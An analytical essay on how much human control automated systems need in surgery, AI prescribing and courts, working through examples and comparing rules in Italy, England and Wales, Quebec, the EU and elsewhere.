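Diplomats in Geneva need the consent of 128 states to set a limit on autonomous weapons. A single country can regulate its own hospitals and courts, and can tighten a limit that proves too loose. But it still has to decide which tasks need a person and how much that person must do. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the debate about weapons offers a method for this, and they apply it first to surgery and then to courts.

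The method has three steps. The first is to list the functions that a machine performs or could perform. The second is to identify which of these are critical, using the same tests as for weapons: how closely the law regulates the function, whether responsibility depends on it, and whether it involves moral choices about protected interests. The third is to decide how much human control each critical function needs, based on the task and on where and how the machine performs it.

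For a weapon, "where" means a place, such as a town or the open sea. For a surgical robot it means a part of the body, and for court software it means an area of law. "How" covers whether the machine follows fixed rules or has learned from examples, and whether people can predict and explain what it does.

### Bone and soft tissue

Surgical robots differ in how much they do by themselves. The da Vinci robot usually just follows the surgeon's hands and filters out tremor. Other robots correct the surgeon, for example by keeping an instrument out of a part of the body it should not enter. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the surgeon has meaningful control over such a robot only if the surgeon can override its corrections.

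The surgical robots ROBODOC and STAR carry out tasks that a surgeon assigns, while the surgeon watches and can step in. ROBODOC mills bone for hip and knee replacements, following a plan that people prepared before the operation. STAR, an experimental robot, stitches intestines together. In tests on pig tissue reported in 2016, it did this better than expert surgeons using manual keyhole techniques, by several standard measures.

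ROBODOC and STAR have the same level of autonomy, but they need different supervision. ROBODOC operates on bone, which is rigid, so measurements taken before the operation stay accurate. STAR operates on intestines, which move as the patient breathes and blood flows, so the surgeon has to check more closely whether the robot is adapting properly. When Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2021, hospitals were using ROBODOC but STAR was still a research prototype, and they attribute this largely to the difference in tissue.

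The plan for the bone sets limits in advance, which works because bone, like a bunker, stays in place, while a target such as a bus can move. The suturing robot STAR still needs to be watched despite its success in tests, because a robot can stitch better than a surgeon on average and still misread an unusual movement that the surgeon would notice.

Supervision is also simpler because the surgeon and the patient decide whether to operate before either robot starts, much as a pilot chooses a target before a guided missile homes in on it. Supervision is harder when a robot proposes how to carry out the operation, as STAR does to a limited extent, because the surgeon has to understand the proposal, compare it with the alternatives and decide in time. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect this to become harder still if robots start to learn from operations that other robots planned.

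One proposal would hold a surgeon responsible for harm that careful supervision of a surgical robot could have prevented. A surgeon who supervised properly could rebut the charge, and responsibility might then pass to someone else. This is fair only if the hospital has trained its surgeons to supervise the robot and made clear what supervising it involves.

### Prescribing from a short list

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which software issues new prescriptions for acne. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the software chooses a treatment. It can select only from preapproved treatment pathways, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It offers no oral medication and does not treat severe acne.

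Prescribing is a critical function. The law closely regulates who may do it, a bad prescription raises the question of who is responsible, and the treatment affects a person's body. The short list of drugs doesn't change this, but it limits the damage a bad choice can do, just as a small warhead limits the damage a weapon can do.

However, the list limits only the harm that the treatments themselves can cause. If the software mistook a skin cancer for acne, even a harmless cream could delay the diagnosis.

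Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
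- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the software passed to a physician.

ASCO AI in Oncology describes the checks slightly differently, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

Reviewing a decision afterwards can help a patient with acne, because a physician who finds within a week that a cream was a poor choice can tell the patient to stop using it. The same review would come too late for the victim of a missile strike. In medicine, later review therefore makes sense only for treatments whose harm is slow and reversible.

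To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The second condition is less strict than it sounds, because even if 3% of patients suffered a serious reaction, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. The agreement rate could also be misleading, because physicians who see the software's choice first may defer to it. Utah could get a more reliable figure by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the software's choice.

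In an earlier pilot in Utah, software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for a fixed list of nearly 200 medications, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The list is much longer than Nolla's, but a clinician has already chosen the drug for each patient.

Even so, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which the board had learned about only after the launch. The board in effect treated renewal as a critical function, arguing that every refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" because a patient may have developed side effects or may no longer benefit from the drug.

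The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explained that physicians were still approving every renewal, and that the software had to check for side effects, drug interactions and continued effectiveness, and pass complicated cases to a physician. So the state agreed that patients must be reassessed, but thought software might eventually do it. Jensen and the ICRC have a similar disagreement about weapons.

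The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, bars the company from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the software's output. An injured patient can therefore sue the company even if no physician saw the prescription, but the clause does not give a physician control over the prescription.

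### The parts of a court case

Suppose a tenant stops paying rent because the heating has been broken for two months, and the landlord asks a court for the unpaid rent and an eviction order. The court has to perform six functions:

- **Admissibility:** decide what it may consider, such as a phone call that the tenant secretly recorded.
- **Fact-finding:** establish what happened, including whether the tenant reported the fault.
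- **Interpretation:** work out what the law means when it requires a home to be fit to live in.
- **Application:** decide whether this flat, at 14 degrees, was fit to live in.
- **Remedy:** reduce the rent, order repairs or evict the tenant.
- **Written reasons:** explain the decision.

The three tests for weapons don't separate these functions very well, because the law regulates all of them and each can affect someone's rights. A more useful test is whether a function decides who wins the case or what happens to the loser.

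By that standard, deciding admissibility is sometimes a critical function. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat it as routine and as one of the best candidates for automation. That view is reasonable for checking whether a document arrived before a deadline. But if the only strong evidence against a defendant is a confession, the judge who decides whether the police obtained it by threats may be deciding the case.

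Fact-finding is a critical function in almost any case where the parties disagree about what happened. Software can take over part of it without appearing to decide anything. A program that reduces 2,000 pages of evidence to ten determines what the judge will read. If it leaves out a tenant's only email to the landlord about the heating, the judge may conclude that the landlord never knew. Such a program is similar to one that nominates a building for attack and leaves the final decision to an officer.

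Interpretation is critical when a law has more than one plausible meaning, especially because later courts may follow the first court's reading. Applying the law to a case corresponds to the last step in targeting, which goes from a type of target to a particular tank. A parliament can require homes to be fit to live in, but someone still has to decide whether a particular flat meets that standard in a particular winter.

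A court's remedy can involve both calculation, such as working out the interest on unpaid rent, and judgment, such as deciding whether a family should lose its home. Judges have already used chatbots for both. Carnat's *Automation as Delegation of Power* cites documented cases from Colombia, Mexico, Peru and India in which judges used ChatGPT for tasks ranging from researching whether a patient's autism therapy was covered to calculating child support.

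Writing the reasons for a decision is the hardest function to classify. Carnat describes a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who reached a decision, had a language model write reasons for it, and then revised the text. Because the judges had already decided, one could argue that the reasons changed nothing and the model only saved them typing.

Writing out the reasons for a decision helps a judge test it. A judge who cannot explain why a tenant should lose may realise that the tenant should win. Much of that test is lost when a language model writes the reasons, because it can usually produce plausible ones for either result. Judges have long let human clerks draft their judgments, which is fairly safe when the judge gives the clerk the reasons but riskier when the judge gives only the result. One precaution would be to have the model also write the best case for the opposite result, and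 to require the judge to explain in their own words why it fails.

### Four levels of control in court

Amoroso and Tamburrini want people in court to fill the same roles as people who control weapons. A person has to catch errors of fact or law, someone has to be accountable for a wrongful decision, and a moral agent has to make the decisions about people's freedom, welfare and property. They propose four levels of control to match these roles to particular tasks. A higher number means less human control, as on the scale for weapons, but this scale starts at zero.

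| Level | What the person and the program do | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A person does the work with a program's support | Generally, if the person has proper training, the program is transparent and the person is not biased by it |
| L1 | A program recommends a decision and a person approves it or justifies departing from it | Routine tasks, and at most for decisions that affect fundamental rights |
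| L2 | A program issues a binding decision and a person checks it only if a party asks | Routine tasks, but not decisions that affect fundamental rights |
| L3 | A program issues a decision that is binding and final | Only for rights that people are free to give up, and only if everyone concerned gives informed consent |

Amoroso and Tamburrini also consider unpredictable methods, such as deep learning, a strong reason to require L0. Since today's language models all use deep learning, this would keep most new court software at L0 and leave L1 and L2 mainly to programs that follow fixed rules.

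L1 is more dangerous than its place in the table suggests. A judge who agrees with the program can approve its recommendation, but one who disagrees has to write an explanation. This encourages judges to agree, even in cases about a person's liberty. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow a similar arrangement for weapons, in which a program selects one target and a person approves it, only as an exception. Judges have more time than soldiers, and a court could remove the imbalance by requiring reasons for every decision, whether or not the judge follows the program.

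The exception at L3 depends on what counts as consent. Two companies with lawyers might sensibly agree to let software settle a dispute over a late delivery, but a customer who accepts such a term by ticking a box to open a bank account has hardly consented in the same way.

### An unpaid invoice and a custody dispute

A supplier claims that a café has not paid an €800 invoice for coffee beans. A program checks that the invoice matches the delivery record, that the due date has passed and that no payment has arrived. It then orders the café to pay, unless the owner objects within 30 days.

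L2 suits this case well because the task is mostly formal checking, the area of law is small money claims, and the program follows fixed rules that anyone can inspect. If the owner replies that the beans were mouldy, the dispute is no longer routine and a judge has to hear it.

The review is weak because it depends on an objection. Suppose the program issues 10,000 orders and 200 are wrong. Judges can correct all 200 if everyone affected objects, but if only a quarter do, 150 wrong orders stand. Many who don't object may be ill, unable to read the letter, or afraid of courts. Courts that work entirely by hand have a similar problem, since they often rule for the creditor when a debtor does not reply. But automation could make claims so cheap that creditors file many more, including weak ones.

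Suppose two parents have separated, and the mother wants to move 300 kilometres away for work and take their nine-year-old daughter with her. The father wants the girl to stay near her school and friends. The law requires the court to do what is best for the child.

Software could handle routine work such as scheduling hearings, transcribing testimony and calculating child support from a formula. But to decide where the girl should live, the court has to judge how each parent would care for her, how much her own wishes should count, and whether a better-paid job would outweigh the loss of weekly contact with her father. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require L0, or L1 at most, for this decision.

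They reject L2 here because a program would make the decision, even if only provisionally. A provisional decision can also become hard to reverse. If the program wrongly let the mother move and a judge reviewed the case eight months later, the girl might have settled into a new school, and moving her back could be worse for her than letting her stay.

The size of a claim doesn't always show how much it matters. An €800 debt is a nuisance for a café but may be a month's rent for someone on a low income. A court could ask about hardship before it enforces an automated order, and refer the debtor to a person if the payment would leave them unable to afford housing or food.

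### When the rules run out

Judges apply rules that other people wrote beforehand, so limits set in advance are normal in law. It may seem odd that such limits can govern a courtroom if they are too weak to control a weapon.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why general rules cannot settle every case, a feature he called open texture. He imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park, which clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and because they have not thought about the toy car, they have not decided whether a quiet park matters more than a child's fun. Another person has to decide that when someone brings a toy car to the park.

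A commander who sends a weapon to look for tanks has both of these problems. The commander may not foresee that the relief column will turn back, and may therefore never have decided whether the tank would still be worth destroying if it did. A statute is safer than a target profile mainly because a judge reads it before it is applied. Lawmakers can leave a question open for a judge to answer, but a commander can't leave one open for someone to answer later if nobody can contact the weapon.

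Even an apparently clear rule may need a judge. In his debate with Hart over a rule banning vehicles from a park, Lon Fuller asked what the rule would mean for local patriots who wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out. Similarly, a captured tank that an army is towing away still matches the target profile, although there is no reason to destroy it.

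Lawmakers can make rules more precise. A voting age of 18 excludes some sensible 17-year-olds, but officials can apply it without arguing about anyone's maturity. Software can also apply such a rule well, because lawmakers have already accepted that the rule will sometimes be crude.

Lawmakers deliberately kept the instruction to do what is best for a child vague so that a judge would look at the particular family. A programmer who turned it into a formula, with 20 points for a stable home and 15 for a nearby school, would be replacing the law with a more precise rule that no parliament had passed. Carnat discusses the legal scholar Danielle Citron's similar point from 2008 that automated systems can in effect delegate the power to make rules. A system that learned its weights from past judgments would have the same problem, and the court might not be able to find out what the weights were.

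Limits set in advance are strong in court when lawmakers deliberately wrote a precise rule and a person can handle the cases it does not fit. When software has to make a judgment that lawmakers deliberately left to a judge, these limits are about as weak as they are on the battlefield.

### Where courts and battlefields differ

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, used legal process to argue against autonomous weapons. A court has to weigh the evidence and consider whether a rule should apply in the circumstances, and the accused can appeal to another person's understanding. In Asaro's view, software can help people with this work but cannot relieve them of the duty to do it. Likewise, a human must determine that a decision to kill is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case".

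The comparison shows that, in court and on the battlefield, a person must answer for applying a general rule to a particular individual. But it is a stronger argument about weapons than about courts, because courts have several protections that battlefields lack.

A court can overturn a judgment on appeal and return the money. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, and its target cannot ask for a review, so L2 is conceivable for an invoice dispute but absurd for a weapon. Still, a successful appeal cannot give back months spent in jail, and many people cannot afford to appeal. A faulty program might also repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone won an appeal. The court could then search for every case with the same fault, which is much harder when hundreds of judges have each made different mistakes.

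Hearings also let the parties explain their circumstances, which helps a court discover that a rule does not fit, provided that the parties are not limited to a form with fixed boxes. A tenant can tell the court about an email that no programmer expected, whereas a tank crew cannot tell a drone that its strike has become pointless.

Being heard may matter even when it does not change the result. Farooqui's *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* cites research on how people judge legal procedures, which suggests that they care about being listened to and treated with respect. Farooqui argues that an AI judge could reach the right result and still fail to meet this need, because it cannot really listen or empathise. This is less obvious now that a language model can respond to every point a party makes, which a judge with 40 cases a day may not do. Some people might feel better heard by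 the model, but that feeling would be misplaced if nothing they said could affect the outcome.

Courts usually have time for a person to decide. A judge can adjourn a custody case and call the child's teacher. The best argument for letting a machine act without approval comes from missile defence, where a person might be too slow to save the ship. Courts therefore have less reason than navies to let a machine act alone, although delay causes harm too. A small supplier that waits two years for a court to order payment may go bankrupt.

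Finally, consistency matters more in court than in war. Two tenants with the same broken heating can reasonably expect the same result whichever judge they get, so uniform rules are valuable even when a decision tailored to one case might have been slightly better. Uniform rules lack this value in war, because an army that attacks one lawful target doesn't have to attack others like it, and armies often spare lawful targets.

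These differences make automation less dangerous in court, but not all of them strengthen the case for it. Appeals and hearings protect people mainly because someone with authority can listen and change the result, and the extra time makes it easier to involve such a person.

### Consistency, access and cost

Supporters of automated judging expect it to be faster, cheaper and more consistent. Farooqui cites Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, who envisages online courts that resolve disputes faster and more cheaply. Farooqui also cites Chinese officials who promote AI as a way to handle millions of routine cases. Amoroso and Tamburrini add the hope that software will be more impartial.

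Automation could save judges a lot of time. If a judge spent 15 minutes on each of the 10,000 invoice claims above, the work would take 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. If 500 debtors objected and each received an hour's hearing, judges would need only 500 hours. They could spend the other 2,000 on custody disputes and evictions. Automating routine cases could give people more human attention where they need it most, but only if the government did not respond by employing fewer judges.

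Access is perhaps the strongest argument for automated judgments. Someone who is owed €300 may never sue, because a lawyer would cost more than the debt. The alternative to an automated judgment is then no judgment, and a program that is right 98% of the time could be a great improvement. The argument doesn't extend to cases that people bring despite the cost. Parents who disagree about custody need a decision, and a state that cannot provide a judge soon enough could hire more judges.

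Software can treat cases consistently without treating them fairly, because it can compare them only on the facts it records. Two fathers may have the same income, working hours and distance from the school, while only one has a daughter who is afraid of him. A program that recorded only income, hours and distance would treat the two fathers identically.

### Would the law stop changing?

Judgments also shape the law, because when courts gradually change how they read a rule, later courts can follow. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that widespread automation would stop such changes. They distinguish between applying a moral or legal rule uniformly, which machines can do, and revising it as society's views change, which they thought machines would not be able to do for a long time. They cite a 2016 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights warned that case law that fails to evolve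 could hinder reform.

For much of the twentieth century, for example, many American courts presumed in custody cases that young children belonged with their mothers. Most states abandoned this presumption only in the century's last decades. Software trained on the older judgments would have kept applying it.

Training a program on past decisions could even make the law more rigid. Suppose that in 100 evenly matched cases, judges gave custody to the mother in 80 and to the father in 20. A program that always chose the more likely result would give custody to the mother in all 100. If its developers then retrained it on its own decisions, the 20 judgments that might have led to a new approach would gradually disappear from the record.

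Developers could avoid that particular fault, and parliaments can change the law at any time. The worry also has little force for unpaid invoices, where few people want new legal theories. It is strongest for vague standards such as a child's best interests, which parliaments left to judges partly so that their meaning could develop.

A court could also keep a sample of routine cases for human judges, much as Utah's physicians will review a sample of prescriptions. If judges decided one claim in 20 from scratch, without seeing the program's answer, they would notice when a rule started producing unfair results. They would also stay in practice, and the court would learn how often the program and the judges disagreed.

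Software has improved since Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote, and a language model can now produce an argument that a precedent is out of date, an account of how public attitudes have changed and a draft of a new rule. This weakens the claim that automation must stop the law from changing, but raises a different objection. When a court changes the law, voters and lawmakers can identify the judges who did it, read their reasons and respond. If a software update changed a model's interpretation of the law, the law might change in thousands of cases before anyone had decided that it should.

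## What laws and courts reserve to human judges

Almost every rule on AI in the courts reserves the decision to a judge, but few specify what the judge must do before signing it. A rule might require the judge to work through the evidence and the law, or only to approve the result and take responsibility for it.

The difference matters in cases like these. A language model drafts an eviction judgment, and the judge reads and signs it. A risk-scoring tool rates a defendant as dangerous, and the judge orders detention. A program orders a café to pay an invoice, and no judge looks at the claim unless the owner objects.

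### Italy's list of reserved decisions

When Italian courts use AI, Article 15 of Law 132 of September 2025 always reserves to the magistrate "every decision on the interpretation and application of the law", on the assessment of facts and evidence, and on the adoption of measures, which include judgments and orders. In Italy, "magistrate" covers prosecutors as well as judges. The quotation is translated from the official Italian text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale.

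This list clearly covers four of the six functions in the previous section: fact-finding, interpretation, application and remedy. It doesn't mention admissibility, but a judge who excludes a secretly recorded phone call applies the law of evidence, so Article 15 reserves that decision too. The list also leaves out writing reasons. Italy's constitution requires courts to give reasons for their decisions, but Article 15 doesn't require the judge to write them.

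Scholars disagree about how much the article forbids. The original bill allowed AI "exclusively" for organising and simplifying judicial work and for legal research, but parliament later dropped that restriction. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, approves of the change. She argues that nobody can reliably separate supporting a decision from making it, and that a strict ban would only lead judges to hide their use of AI. On this reading, software may help a judge interpret a law or weigh evidence as long as the judge decides and remains accountable. G. Grimaldi reads the same provision as barring AI from both tasks.

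The wording of Article 15 supports Galgani, because it reserves decisions rather than tasks and is written on the assumption that courts will use AI in judicial work. But a judge who glances at the drafted eviction and signs it has also formally made a decision, so the article protects the tenant only if a "decision" requires more than a signature.

Article 14 of the same law lets public authorities use AI only in a supporting role and makes a person solely responsible for the result. The legal scholar Enrico Carloni, whom Galgani cites, argues that if taken seriously, this provision would rule out any significant use of AI in decisions about particular people. If a person has to stay in command of every procedure, the authority loses the speed that made the software attractive. The same argument applies to a court that wants software to draft its judgments.

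Three weeks after parliament passed the law, Italy's judicial council gave more practical guidance in *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura, 2025). The council accepted standard drafts in simple, repetitive cases if a magistrate or an assistant adapts them to the facts. It was more cautious about tools that pick the most relevant precedents, suggest the prevailing interpretation or outline reasons from recurring patterns, because these can influence how the judge evaluates a case.

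### Signing a judgment that software drafted

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published its rules on 9 October 2026 in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, judges must check and approve whatever AI produces for their judicial work, and they stay answerable for it. On its own, that rule would let a judge check an eviction order drafted by AI and sign it.

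The statement also prohibits AI from determining outcomes or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026). This second rule requires much more than checking the AI's output. If a model produced both the decision to evict the tenant and the argument for it, a judge who only checked them for mistakes would not have done the reasoning.

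Sir Colin Birss, the judge who issued the statement, avoids this problem by using AI to improve his reasons after he has worked them out. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* reports that he finishes a judgment himself and then uploads it to a secure chatbot, which looks for inconsistencies.

Quebec's courts have made that order of work close to compulsory. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited invented cases. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026) reports that the province's courts responded with joint guidelines under which generative AI cannot replace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (Lee, 2026) explains that judges may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they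 have written, but not to draft the reasons. A Quebec judge who had a model draft the eviction decision would break the guidelines even after editing every paragraph.

That is stricter than Canadian law has been about judges copying from people. In *Cojocaru*, a medical negligence case that reached the Supreme Court of Canada in 2013, the trial judge had taken 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the plaintiffs' submissions. The Supreme Court held that copying was not enough by itself to overturn the judgment. A challenger had to show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had not considered the issues independently.

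There is good reason to be stricter with a language model. The judge in *Cojocaru* had heard the other side's lawyers attack the plaintiffs' arguments, but if only the judge sees a model's draft, nobody else can challenge it.

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered whether a judge in Cartagena had breached due process by using ChatGPT. The judge had asked it about an autistic child's right to treatment without certain fees, and had included the questions and answers in the judgment. The court found no breach because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT. The court also warned that AI must not replace human reasoning and told the body that governs the judiciary to write guidelines. If the judge had asked ChatGPT first and adopted its answer, the court would probably have found a breach.

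The court could examine how the judge had used a chatbot because the judge had disclosed it. An appeal court normally sees only the finished reasons, which look the same whether the judge wrote them before or after asking a chatbot.

Under 2022 guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, which sounds equally firm, AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes, and judges may use its results only for reference. But the guidance also encourages software that helps draft legal documents or warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. A judge could sign an eviction order drafted by software and still comply, as long as the decision was officially the judge's own. The warnings might also discourage judges from departing from the usual result, since only unusual judgments trigger them.

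Spain's judicial council issued its own instruction in January 2026. In Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026), *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, the judge Andrés Montalbán Losada sees the main challenge as keeping the judge the intellectual author of the decision, so that help from software does not turn into delegation without anyone noticing. This describes the problem better than a rule about signatures does, but intellectual authorship is hard to enforce because a judge who has read 30 persuasive drafts in a row may sincerely believe that the conclusions are the judge's own.

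The justification for a ban affects how long it will last. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, as stating that it does not use AI for decisions or reasons "because it does not engage in a reasoning process". That justification is already weak, since current models can work through a legal problem step by step. Quebec's justification, that judging is the responsibility of judges, does not depend on what software can do.

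A court's duty to give reasons might set a firmer limit on what it can delegate. According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira asks how much of its work a court can hand over before the result is no longer a judgment in the legal sense. A model's draft may be good enough if reasons are only meant to let a party understand and appeal the result. But if they are also supposed to show why the judge reached that result, a draft that the judge adopted afterwards is misleading, even when every sentence in it is correct.

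### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid this rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the software recommends.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts, and a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted this, the applicant might have had nobody to question, since the agency would have denied deciding anything and the bank would not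 have known how the agency calculated the score.

The ruling does not apply directly to the risk scores judges use, because it concerned contracts and a separate EU directive governs most data processing in criminal cases. But that directive has a similar rule on automated decisions, and the court's reasoning fits risk scores too. If judges detain nearly everyone with a high score because of the score, the program has in effect decided who goes to jail.

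As with officers who approve targets, a high rate of agreement would not prove that judges rely on the score. Suppose judges detain 80 of every 100 high-risk defendants when they see the score. They rely on it very little if they would have detained 78 without it, but heavily if they would have detained 40. A court could find out by showing judges the score only in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County did.

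*SCHUFA* could apply to a drafted judgment in the same way. The important question would be how often judges reach a different result without the draft, not how many of its words they change.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. The Act classifies many other tools for assessing evidence or the risk of reoffending as high-risk and permits them under strict conditions.

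### Orders that no judge has read

Article 22 of the GDPR permits fully automatic decisions when a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Germany has long allowed its courts to process payment orders by machine. The court does not check whether the debt exists, and the debtor has two weeks to object before the creditor can apply for an enforcement order. An automatic order against the café could therefore be lawful under the GDPR. The regulation also protects only individuals, so it would cover the café's owner but not the café itself if it is a company.

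The program that orders the café to pay may not count as AI. The AI Act's definition is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and Italy's law follows the EU definition. Article 15 of the Italian law might then cover a model that had learned from old judgments but not the café's program. Ordinary Italian procedure would still require a judge to issue the order.

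Treating the two kinds of software differently makes some sense, because fixed rules are easier to inspect. But even a simple rule can decide a case. A program that orders eviction after two missed payments follows a rule anyone can read, yet it would evict a tenant who had a good legal reason to withhold the rent.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, set demanding conditions for such programs in judgment 2270 of 2019. An algorithm had assigned newly hired teachers to schools across the country. Some teachers complained that it had sent them far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues had received the posts they wanted. The court accepted that authorities could automate large-scale, standardised work, but it treated the algorithm as a legal rule, so people had to be able to understand it and a court had to be able to review it in full.

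The judgment is unusually favourable to limits set in advance. The court required officials to exercise all their discretion while designing the software, and the rules had to provide a reasonable solution for every possible case, even the most improbable. It did not require an official to reconsider each teacher's posting.

Few rules can meet that standard, for the reason Hart gave about vehicles in the park. A rule for checking invoice dates might meet it, but nobody could write down in advance what is best for every child whose parents separate. The Council of State was also ruling on public administration, not on judges. Later the same year, in judgment 8472, it added that a person must be able to check an automated decision and confirm or reject it.

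The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, issued a non-binding charter on AI in judicial systems in 2018. Its principle "under user control" means that judges should be able to review the data behind a result and should not have to follow that result. Litigants should be told whether AI has processed their case and be able to object, so that a court hears them directly. The café's owner would need a clear notice that a program had issued the order and a form for disputing it.

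New Law Journal's *Justice at the algorithm's edge* (2026) describes how lawyers in England have discussed using AI to help decide low-value claims. The October statement would allow AI to assist but not to decide who wins. A judge would have to approve each order, which raises the same problem as the officer who approves targets in 20 seconds.

### Whether the judge can really check

The AI Act's main rules for courts concern high-risk systems, including those that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises the article as requiring that overseers be aware of a system's limitations and of automation bias and, where appropriate, be able to disregard, override or stop the system.

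These duties allow a judge to disagree with the software, but they do not require the judge to think through the case first. The Act's preamble goes further and states that the final decision must remain a human-driven activity. But a preamble only guides how courts interpret a law, and a judge who approves a draft can easily be described as driving the decision.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for its high-risk rules, and Italy's judicial council planned around that date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules by up to 16 months for uses such as those in courts, so courts may not have to comply until after August 2026.

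Some court software is exempt from the high-risk rules because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. According to Galgani, the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 classed software that transcribes a hearing as low-risk, but not software that also summarises the hearing or picks out the main arguments. The distinction is reasonable, since a summary can leave out relevant evidence, such as a tenant's email about the heating. But the boundary is difficult to draw in practice, because a court might buy a transcription program and receive the summary feature in an update a few months later.

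Administrative decisions in courts can also affect the outcome of a case. Galgani mentions a Polish court that has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether using software to allocate cases to judges is compatible with the right to an independent tribunal. Barboza and Buss (2026) argue in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?") that Brazil's national rules on AI in courts still leave decisive stages of judging uncontrolled. Reserving the final decision for a human judge helps little if software has already chosen the judge, the evidence and the precedents.

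*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), from a committee of the British Parliament, covers human reviewers in general, not just judges. It concludes that putting a person in the loop is not enough for "meaningful human involvement". The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view of the automated result, not one simply shaped by the system. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view.

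The committee's report is a recommendation, but it is useful for interpreting the English judges' statement. A judge who receives only the model's summary of a tenant's case cannot form an independent view of the case, however carefully the judge reads the draft. To verify the draft, the judge would have to go back to the evidence.

Galgani doubts that judges will supervise software much better than other people do, since they also lack information about how it works. It would be more realistic to add specialist bodies that test systems before courts adopt them and keep checking how judges use them. In Italy, the justice ministry authorises the systems, and Galgani wants the judicial council to have a formal role, as it does in Spain. A government that chooses the software judges rely on could influence cases without contacting a judge.

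Even when a system has been tested, however, judges need time to check its outputs. The Italian council's recommendations make time a condition of independence, because judges can think critically only if they have long enough to check an output and then adopt it or depart from it with reasons. The council wants AI mainly to free time for decisions, not just to increase the number of them. None of the rules discussed here sets a minimum time for this review. If a court expected 20 drafted judgments a day, a judge working eight hours would have 24 minutes for each, including reading the file.

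The table applies the main rules to the three cases.

| Rule | A judge signs a drafted judgment | A judge relies on a risk score | A program orders payment unless someone objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Article 15 | Allows it if the judge really decides, though scholars disagree | Allows it as advice | Forbids it if the program counts as AI |
| England and Wales, 2026 statement | Forbids it if the draft displaces the judge's reasoning | Forbids it if the score determines the outcome | Forbids it |
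| Quebec, 2026 guidelines | Forbids it | Forbid it if generative AI assesses the risk | Forbid it if generative AI decides the claim |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Could restrict it if the judge draws strongly on the draft | Could restrict it on the same test, but a separate directive covers most criminal cases | Allows it if a law provides safeguards |
| EU AI Act | Allows it under the high-risk rules | Bans some crime predictions and allows other scores under strict conditions | May not cover a program that only follows fixed rules |
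| Council of Europe, 2018 charter | Accepts it if the judge is free to depart from the draft | Accepts it on the same condition | Accepts it if the debtor can have a court hear the case |
| China, 2022 guidance | Accepts it if the judge takes responsibility | Accepts it for reference | Forbids it |
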